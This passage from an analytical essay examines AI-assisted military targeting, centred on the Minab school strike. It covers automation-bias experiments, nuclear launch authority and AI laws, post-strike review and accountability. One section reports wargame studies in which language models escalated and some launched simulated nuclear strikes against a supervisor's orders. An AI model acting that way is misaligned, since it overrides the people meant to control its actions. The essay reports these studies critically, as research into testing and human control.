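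The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. In July the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter complaining that Congress had not received it either, although investigators had reportedly submitted it in April. Most of what the public knows about the targeting process therefore comes from unnamed officials, and their accounts stress different failures:

- Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays a Bloomberg report that the inquiry found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database.
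- Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated alerts to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were part of the software used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Semafor's sources blamed people and old data, not AI. Reviewers who did not compare new satellite images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the record.

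These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended the school, as Bloomberg reported, because people had not corrected an error in the record. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His is an informed opinion from outside the operation, and it does not establish what that person knew when approving the strike.

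If CNN's sources are right, staff accepted the software's target but dismissed its warning. Both choices saved time, which suggests that pressure for speed can matter as much as trust in the software.

### What the experiments measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on both in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

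After five practice rounds, each person had to identify ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, and the person could change their own. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its answer was right.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The rate was 20% among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A short course might make people more trusting before longer experience makes them more careful. People also switched more readily on advice from a well-tested human than from a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when neither had finished testing.

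Switching can be the right choice. During practice, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The main results count switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance more than bias.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to a military sample in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which a careful person could find the right answer without help.

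| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. They also switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%), while testing made little difference to the public. This supports giving reviewers honest information about how well software has performed.

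The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The adviser was right in about half the rounds, so rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct answers. The count probably includes cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence that they distrusted the AI.

The experiment also cannot establish that training caused the gap. The cadets were better at the task, knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the comparison group. The gap remained after adjustment for skill and knowledge, but people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

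Neither group was doing a targeting officer's job, and the differences do not all point the same way.

| | In the experiments | In a targeting staff | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | People answer, then see the advice | The nomination usually comes first | Higher in real work |
| Wrong advice | About half the time | Less often, if the software is useful | Higher in real work |
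| Evidence | One picture and a guide to three features | Several sources, perhaps based on one record | Unclear |
| Time | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | Seconds to days | Depends on the command |
| Consequences | None for anyone's life | Possible deaths, with lawyers and senior officers involved | Lower, if staff have time |

The rate of wrong advice may matter most. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good nominations in a row may barely look at the next one, while a participant whose adviser is wrong half the time has good reason to stay alert.

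The experiments also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they notice something the software omits, such as a school beside a base. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is still little evidence about experienced officers under the pressure of war.

### A thousand nominations

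To illustrate the effect of review time, suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The share of mistakes that reviewers catch is also an assumption, and for simplicity they never reject a correct target.

| | 20 seconds each | 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 250 hours |
| Assumed share of mistakes caught | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong targets approved | 80 | 20 |
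| Wrong targets as a share of those approved | 8.2% | 2.2% |

A person approves every target in both cases, but the quick review only reduces the share of mistakes from 10% to 8.2%, so the result depends almost entirely on the software. Preventing another 60 wrong approvals with the longer review takes about 244 hours, or roughly four hours of work for each.

Four hours is little time to spend on avoiding an attack on the wrong building. The review would not need an enormous staff either. At the pace of the war with Iran, spending 15 minutes reviewing each target struck would take about 86 hours a day, the work of 11 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing three nominations for every target struck would take about 32 people. Finding enough qualified analysts might still be difficult, and a launcher that is about to move could be gone before they finish.

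A command can also review some nominations for longer than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 nominations are near civilians and contain 20 of the mistakes. Giving those 200 the longer review and the rest 20 seconds each would take about 54 hours. Reviewers would approve 68 wrong targets in all, but only four near civilians, compared with 16 under the quick review. This works only if staff know where the civilians are, and the record at Minab lacked that information.

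More time helps less when reviewers rely on the same data as the software. If half the 100 mistakes come from an outdated database that the reviewers also trust, they will not find those mistakes by studying it longer. If they catch 80% of the other 50, they will still approve 60 wrong targets, three times as many as in the table. Reviewers could catch more mistakes in ten minutes with a recent satellite image than in an hour with the old data.

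### Can approval become an empty formality?

Some people fear that even careful officers will approve AI-recommended targets without enough scrutiny. The software has already chosen what the officer sees. Approving a target takes one click, while rejecting it may require a reason and leave the day's list short. Each correct recommendation also makes checking the next one seem less necessary. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* sees people's over-reliance on AI as the main danger, more than the technology itself.

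Commanders can add to the pressure by treating the number of strikes as a measure of success. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that militaries mainly use these programs to generate as many valuable targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. An official at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, praised it for engaging targets at "the speed of thought", according to GovCIO Media.

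Governments also have a political reason to keep a person in the process even if that person decides little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country. An official can truthfully reassure the public that a human approves every strike without saying how long each approval takes.

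The reply is that people made terrible targeting mistakes long before they had this software. Stanley argues that humans and machines each err alone but can reduce mistakes by checking each other. The machine would process the data quickly, and the person would consider context and the law. Software could compare satellite images of thousands of sites every week, which no staff could do by hand, and flag a new wall or playground. After Minab, Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*.

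Both arguments can be right about the same program, because commanders decide how much of the time it saves goes to checking targets and how much to producing more of them. Suppose ten analysts have a total of 80 working hours a day. Without software, each target takes seven hours to prepare and one to check, so they finish ten. Software then reduces the preparation to one hour. If they still produce ten targets, they can spend seven hours checking each. If the commander wants 64, they have 15 minutes to check each.

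### Evidence that would help to decide

The share of nominations that reviewers reject doesn't by itself show how carefully they check. Reviewers who reject 2% may be inattentive, or the software may be right 98% of the time. A better test is to add known mistakes to the list during exercises and count how many the reviewers find. Repeating the test at 50, 200 and 500 nominations a day would show whether checking gets worse as the volume rises.

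Records from real operations could show how long staff spent on each target, whether they opened any source other than the summary, and what they did when the software warned them about old data. Since staff plan strikes within Maven, the Pentagon presumably has many of these records already. It would support Stanley if staff spent more time checking each target after they began using Maven, but his critics would have the stronger case if that time fell while the number of strikes grew.

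Neither measure shows whether the final results improved. To find out, investigators would have to compare mistaken strikes with and without the software, in similar places and against similar targets. Shabibi attempted roughly this comparison for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. But the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and the United States had loosened its rules for attacks in Somalia earlier that year, so the analysis cannot separate the software's effect from that of the new rules. A fairer trial would give two teams the same old intelligence files but only one team the software, then check their answers against the known use of each site.

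## Why is nuclear launch treated separately?

Nuclear launch is treated separately because one order could kill millions of people, nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, and the other side would probably retaliate before anyone could investigate a mistake. In conventional war, the authority to approve an attack moves up the chain of command as the expected harm grows, but for American nuclear weapons it rests with the president alone. Even governments that want autonomous weapons for other uses have promised to keep a person in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

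### Who may order a US launch

The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) describes how a US president would order a nuclear launch. If warning systems detected an attack, the president would join an emergency call with the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A military aide always stays close to the president with a case called the "football", which reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president could choose one of these plans or, if there was time, ask for an alternative from Strategic Command, the headquarters that controls US nuclear forces. The president would then prove their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and send the order.

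| Role | Who holds it | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Crews who watch satellites and radars | Report a possible attack |
| Advise | The defense secretary, the chairman and other senior officers | Recommend, though the president can ignore them |
| Approve | The president | Order a launch or decline to |
| Authenticate | Officers at the Pentagon | Confirm that the order comes from the president |
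| Carry out | Strategic Command and the weapons' crews | Launch, and refuse only an illegal order |

Authentication uses codes to establish only that the president gave the order, not whether the order is wise. An officer who thinks it unwise has no right to withhold confirmation, so this step is not a second approval. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. He would help to authenticate an order and make sure that the president was "fully informed", but the president did not need his consent.

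The law does little to restrain a launch order. Officers must obey orders that are legal and come from a competent authority, so they could refuse a plainly unlawful one. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, past reforms aimed to stop a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo, whereas reformers now worry about an unwise first strike by the president.

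The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons is older than the missiles now used to justify it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the formal policy to 1948, when American nuclear bombs still travelled by aircraft. President Kennedy said in 1962 that "history had given him this power" and that logic did not require a president to hold it.

Today the strongest argument for letting the president alone order a nuclear launch is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in half that time. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. This argument does not apply to a first strike, which the United States has never ruled out. A president considering one might have days to consult Congress, but would not need its consent.

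### Britain and Russia

In Britain only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Each new prime minister also writes a secret "letter of last resort" for the commander of each ballistic missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The prime minister may make this decision years before a commander opens the letter, but it is still made by one person and must be acted on by another.

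Russia's published doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The Soviet Union also built a backup system in the 1980s, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Former Soviet officers have said that the leadership could switch it on in a crisis and that, if sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command failed, a small crew in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Outsiders cannot verify how the system works today or whether it still depends on a crew.

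A serious argument for such a backup is that it discourages an enemy from striking the capital to prevent retaliation. Leaders who trust the backup may also feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. But if nobody has to confirm that an attack has happened, a false signal could start a war that nobody chose. Missile submarines can survive a first strike and wait for orders, so they offer much of the same assurance with less risk of an accidental war.

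### Promises to keep the decision human

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than a ban on automatic launch because it also covers actions that inform the decision, such as warning of an attack.

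In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has some diplomatic weight because China had not joined the United States in such a statement before, but it is not a treaty, and neither government can inspect the other's command system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists this inability to verify human control among the dangers. The two countries discussed AI again in 2026.

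A month after Lima, Congress made it policy, in section 1638 of the 2025 defence act, that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order is genuine and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision. The quoted wording is from CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal law. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation. The section states a policy and sets no penalty.

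### The Senate clause and Gillibrand's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, two House Democrats, a House Republican and a Democratic senator sought such a ban in 2023. Senator Elissa Slotkin also proposed one in a March bill, which her office summarises in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026).

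It is uncertain whether the clause survived the negotiations with the House. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention the clause when it released the negotiated text on December 8. The headings in the first two titles of the House bill do not settle the question, either for this clause or for the committee's other rules. Congress put section 1638 in Title XVI of the earlier act, so a new nuclear clause could well appear in a similar place.

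On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a wider proposal, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute a launch or detonation. The committee left out the ban on using AI to select targets.

The difference matters because staff prepare most nuclear targets long before a president chooses a plan. Suppose software searches satellite images and reports 60 possible mobile missile launchers, and planners put ten of them into a war plan. The committee's clause would allow this. Whether Gillibrand's bill would allow it depends on the meaning of "selection", which the bill does not define. Planners could say that they selected the ten, but a critic could reply that the planners never considered any launcher the software had missed.

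Opponents of a targeting ban can point out that mobile launchers are hard to find and that a plan based on old intelligence is no safer. But the better software gets at finding them, the more another country may fear losing its missiles in a first strike. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such fears could set off an arms race. In a crisis, they could also give that country a reason to fire first.

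Gillibrand's bill might also cover warning systems, though it would require review instead of banning them. A senior official would have to approve "high-consequence" AI in writing before the Pentagon deployed it, after realistic tests and with fallback procedures in place. The definition mentions nuclear command, control and communications, but the list of uses the Pentagon must put in this category includes only nuclear targeting, launch and detonation. The defense secretary might therefore have some choice over whether warning software needs approval.

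| Text | Status | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a later administration can replace | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Which actions are critical |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Political commitment | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning and verification |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Policy in law | Weapon functions, checks on orders, human action in carrying them out | Advice and targeting |
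| Senate committee's clause, 2026 | Draft | The decision to launch or detonate | Warning, targeting and advice |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Proposal | Target selection, launch and detonation | Advice, and perhaps warning |

### The warning a president receives

A president with sole launch authority can still base the decision on a false alarm. Suppose warning software examines 1,000 suspicious signals a year and mistakes one for an attack, while a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. Over 1,000 years, the software would raise 1,000 false alarms and one true one, despite classifying 99.9% of harmless signals correctly. An alert is more likely to be true during a crisis, but leaders are also more likely to believe a false one then.

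Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

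Petrov's case does not prove that he prevented a nuclear war, as people often say. He had no authority to launch, and if he had passed on the alert as genuine, his superiors might have doubted it for the same reasons or waited for radar confirmation. Much of the story comes from interviews he gave years later, and he admitted that he had not been sure. His reasoning would have failed if a real attack had begun with a few missiles. One good guess also doesn't show how often people guess well. On the Vincennes, the crew misread the evidence while the computer had the right altitude. Better software might also have recognised the sunlight that caused Petrov's false alarm.

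Petrov's case supports having someone at the warning stage who knows things the sensors do not measure and is free to reject their warnings. Petrov did not decide whether to launch, so a military could replace an officer in his position with software and still comply with the Senate committee's clause. The 2022 policy is the only one of the American texts that would plausibly prevent this.

### The options and the time to choose

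Staff can narrow a leader's choice before the leader hears of it. The first memo President Truman read on the atomic bomb, in April 1945, assumed that the United States would use it and named Japan as the target. According to Knight-Boyle, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the order that July to bomb one of four Japanese cities. Truman had not helped choose the cities. He could have stopped the attack, but the plan was already under way.

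Software that drafts nuclear options could have a similar influence. If its summary describes three strikes in detail and gives one line to waiting, a president with six minutes may barely consider waiting. Public evidence does not establish that the United States uses AI in this way. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said only that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped analyse large amounts of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the remark and warns that speed could weaken oversight of both the plans and the decisions.

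AI could also give a president more time. If a missile took 15 minutes to arrive, assessing the warning took five, and sending and carrying out an order took four, the president would have six minutes to decide. Software that cut the assessment to two minutes would raise that to nine. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) therefore favours adding AI to the command system, provided that people keep meaningful control. The extra three minutes would be a real gain if someone used them to check the warning against another sensor, but not if the faster assessment left out that check.

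Critics and defenders of prompt launch disagree about how much those minutes matter. Critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War and want presidents to wait out an attack before responding. Defenders answer that a president can already wait, and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. If the defenders are right, warning software matters less than critics fear. But a high confidence score from a trusted program might make an ambiguous signal look clear.

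### Language models in simulated crises

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise two studies of how language models behave when they play national leaders. In the first, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, each of five models made decisions for several countries. They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

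In the second study, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Some launched nuclear strikes in the simulation against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. This finding is more relevant to the question of authority than the general tendency to escalate, because a person still makes the decision when an AI adviser exaggerates a threat, but an AI agent with access to the controls may act without that person's approval.

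Neither study predicts what a president would do. The models faced no deaths, voters or allies, and they chose from actions the researchers had written. A model may also respond as if it were writing a story, and stories about nuclear crises tend to escalate. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. No government says it plans to let a language model order a launch, so the more realistic worry is a model that advises on one.

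The results are still a reason to test such advisers for rare behaviour. If a model recommends a nuclear strike without good cause once in 200 simulated crises, testers need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To test the danger to human control more directly, researchers could give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, include some false warnings, and compare how often the officials chose to wait.

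## Who checks the result, and who answers for it?

After a conventional strike, staff usually have time to find out what they hit. Their findings affect both the next strike and any punishment for the last one, because a commander who has been told of a system's mistakes can no longer claim not to have known about them.

### Did the weapon hit the right thing?

American forces check their strikes through battle damage assessment. Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes three stages. In the first two, analysts answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target and damaged it. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the satellite images and other intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

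A strike can pass the basic checks even if its target was a mistake. The missiles at Minab apparently landed where staff had aimed them, so on a form that covered only aim and damage, staff could have recorded a destroyed school as a success. Civilian-harm investigators ask who was at the site, whether the law protected them and why staff did not know this. They may need witness accounts, hospital records and residents' photographs, which targeting staff rarely collect.

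An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence of a strike on the school's site almost immediately. Analysts finished the first two stages within a week, according to Cohen's sources, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Another official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together, but one of the sources disagreed. The sources also suggested a motive for avoiding the review. A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim that they "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Whether or not that explains the delay at Minab, it gives analysts who saw it happen a reason to soften their next report.

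During the delay, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators' interviews had revealed, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used it. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the findings back until after the elections on November 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the findings by early December.

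### When a mistake counts as a success

If developers train a model on the results of strikes, a wrong "success" label can teach it to repeat the mistake. Suppose a command attacks 1,000 targets that software nominated, and 100 of them are wrong. Every weapon lands where its crew aimed it, and inquiries later uncover ten of the mistakes. The database then contains 990 successes, including 90 attacks on wrong targets, and the recorded error rate is 1% instead of 10%.

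A model retrained on these records learns from 90 false examples of what a target looks like. If developers use the same records to test the new version, they will count it as correct each time it repeats one of those 90 mistakes. A commander who reads that the software is right 99% of the time may then shorten the checks, and inquiries may uncover even fewer mistakes. Rejected nominations don't correct the records either, because nobody attacks those sites and analysts have little reason to go back to them.

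There is no public account of whether Maven learns from strike results, so this is a risk for such systems in general, not an explanation of Minab. A simple precaution is to record separately whether the weapon hit its aim point and whether the aim point was a proper target, allowing "unknown" for the second. Developers can then leave the unknown cases out of the training data and test each version on examples that people outside the targeting staff have checked.

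### What an investigator needs to see

An investigator has to reconstruct what the software proposed and what each person knew when they acted. Memory is a poor guide once everyone knows that the building was a school. Besides the time reviewers spent, the sources they opened and their response to warnings, the useful records include:

- the version of the model, its confidence threshold and the scores it gave the target
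- the data behind the nomination, with the date of each item
- what the screen showed each reviewer
- who approved the attack, under what authority and against what deadline

Public accounts of Minab disagree about what Anthropic's Claude did. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 on the first day of the war. A log that separated Claude's output from the rest of Maven's would show which is right.

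It is also unclear who was supposed to notice the old data. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to American reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. CNN's sources, however, described warnings that commanders bypassed. A record of every alert displayed to reviewers would show whether the software gave no warning or people ignored one.

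Logs can mislead too. They can record that an image was open for 40 seconds, but not whether the officer understood it. They also tend to draw attention to whoever clicked last, because that click is easy to find, while a decision six months earlier to leave two databases unconnected may not have been logged.

### Who can take a system out of use?

Several people can restrict a system that has made mistakes, but their powers cover different things.

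| Measure | Who can order it | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using it in one operation | The commander of that operation | Pressure to keep up the pace of attacks |
| Narrow the area, hours or types of target | The same commander, or a superior | The inquiry's findings may not reach them |
| Withdraw it everywhere | The service or office that owns it, the defense secretary or the president | No published rule on how many mistakes are too many |
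| Retrain it or go back to an older version | The office that manages it, with the supplier doing the work | Secret records of the failures |
| Repeat the senior review | The officials who approve autonomous weapons | It covers weapons, not software that only proposes targets |

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, but they do not specify who must do it. Grounding aircraft is a much better established practice. In August 2026, Defense One reported that the Army was about to let its Apache helicopters fly again after grounding them following a deadly crash in Texas.

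Targeting software is harder to suspend because it may serve many headquarters, belong to an office in Washington and contain a supplier's model. Each commander can tell their own staff to stop using it, but when one headquarters discovers a serious fault, it is unclear who must stop the others from using it. The supplier may be the first to understand the fault and can warn its customer, but Trump's June memorandum bars it from disabling a model already in service.

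Even an official with clear authority needs enough checked results to act on. Suppose an update doubles the rate of wrong targets from 2% to 4%. In 100 checked strikes, the official should expect four mistakes instead of two, but four or more would occur about one time in seven even at the old rate. In 500 checked strikes, the official should expect 20 instead of 10, a difference that chance would rarely explain. Pooling results from several commands, as the Senate committee's proposed incident repository might, would reveal the problem sooner. If a fault is both obvious and lethal, officials should be able to act without waiting for statistics.

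### Cuts to the American civilian-harm offices

Most of the people who might have done much of this checking have gone. In 2022, after press reports of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan put specialists in the combatant commands to study the civilian surroundings and assess harm after strikes, as Just Security recounts. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to support them. About 200 people worked on the mission in all, according to ProPublica.

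The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which draws on an unreleased Pentagon report. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials said the centre's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

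The Pentagon also gave up the shared database that would have tracked civilian harm. Its inspector general found that the database had been on course for first use on October 1, 2025, before the Army stopped paying for it (DoD OIG, 2026). The database was meant to serve three of the nine purposes that the law gives the centre. The Army also stopped funding instructors who taught "red teams", independent groups that challenge a plan and look for mistaken targets. The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way and did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

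The programme had problems before the cuts. The inspector general also found slow hiring, unreliable tracking of progress and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to settle each office's responsibilities. Still, DoD OIG judged seven of the plan's 11 objectives mostly complete by February 2025, and progress then stalled or went backwards. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter relaying Bloomberg's reporting, lists staffing cuts among the causes investigators identified for the Minab strike. A larger office might have caught the error, but only if targeting staff had consulted it.

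The effect on assessment after a strike is easier to see. The Intercept reports that in May 2026 Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions had been used. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. For 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths worldwide, which excludes strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths that year from the American campaign in Yemen alone. Outside groups can overcount, because they cannot always tell fighters from civilians. But a military that opens few inquiries will confirm few deaths, whatever the true number. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) add in *From Promise to Peril* that the retreat has left victims without access to amends.

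Software now does some of the work. The centre built an AI assistant that analyses data about civilians in an area, and in an Army exercise it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97%. That figure measures only speed, not how many schools the assistant missed. A current official told The Intercept that a related tool, built with Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

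Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme, according to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). By the end of August, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it, WNMU-FM reported in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026).

### The state, the commander and the person who fires

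Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders and whether or not any soldier is found guilty. The state must end any violation and repair the harm. It is responsible only if there was a violation, and an honest mistake made after every feasible precaution may not be one.

Critics of the Minab strike therefore focus on the precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Crust News reports that a UN fact-finding mission went further in September. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and wrote that the failure to update the database went "beyond mere negligence". The State Department called the mission's report not credible. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s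 Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

It is hard to make a powerful state pay compensation, but it has happened. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability, after Iran sued it at the International Court of Justice.

Criminal guilt is personal and much harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers people who commit or order a war crime, but generally only if they acted with intent and knowledge. An officer who approves a strike on a car full of civilians, sincerely believing that it carries soldiers, has not intentionally attacked civilians. Obeying an order is no excuse if the order was manifestly unlawful, but an order to strike "the launcher at the crossroads" does not look unlawful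 to a crew that cannot see what is there.

Article 28 of the statute deals with commanders who neither committed a crime nor ordered it. A military commander is liable if four things are true:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime.
2. The commander knew of it, or should have known in the circumstances.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it for investigation.
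4. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

Software cannot satisfy the first condition, because it has no intentions and cannot commit a crime. If the officer who trusted the software made an honest mistake, no human subordinate committed a crime either, and the commander is not liable under Article 28, however carelessly they supervised. The court could not ordinarily try the Minab case anyway, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the treaty.

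Military discipline can punish carelessness where the law of war crimes does not. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after its crew mistook the building for another. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime because it concluded that the attack was unintentional. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, thought the penalties far too light.

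### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think machines that learn create a deeper problem than the limits of criminal law. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control.
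3. So neither the makers nor the users are responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. He argued that no one can be when an autonomous weapon kills, because its programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, a commander's orders do not determine what it chooses, and punishing a machine is meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, and compared them to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot be fully blamed.

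One reply is that the commander chose to take the risk. Someone who releases a tiger in a park is to blame precisely because they cannot predict whom it will bite. This is a good answer to premise 1, because people can control whether to use something they cannot predict. Sparrow's defenders can say that this makes the commander guilty of taking a risk, not of the particular death. They can add that two commanders who took the same risk would then deserve the same blame, even if only one of them killed anybody. That seems acceptable. Courts treat drunk drivers in much the same way, though they usually increase the sentence if someone dies.

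Defenders of state responsibility can skip premise 1, since a state must repair a violation whether or not any individual predicted it. Victims then have a party that can pay compensation, but not a person who admits to having done wrong, which matters if Sparrow is right that we owe the dead at least that admission.

Designers can answer for faults they could have found. This reply weakens premise 2 because many military models stop learning before they enter service, and testers can measure how often a fixed version fails even if nobody can explain a particular failure. The reply does not cover systems that keep learning in the field, which Matthias had in mind.

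### One vehicle and a hurried officer

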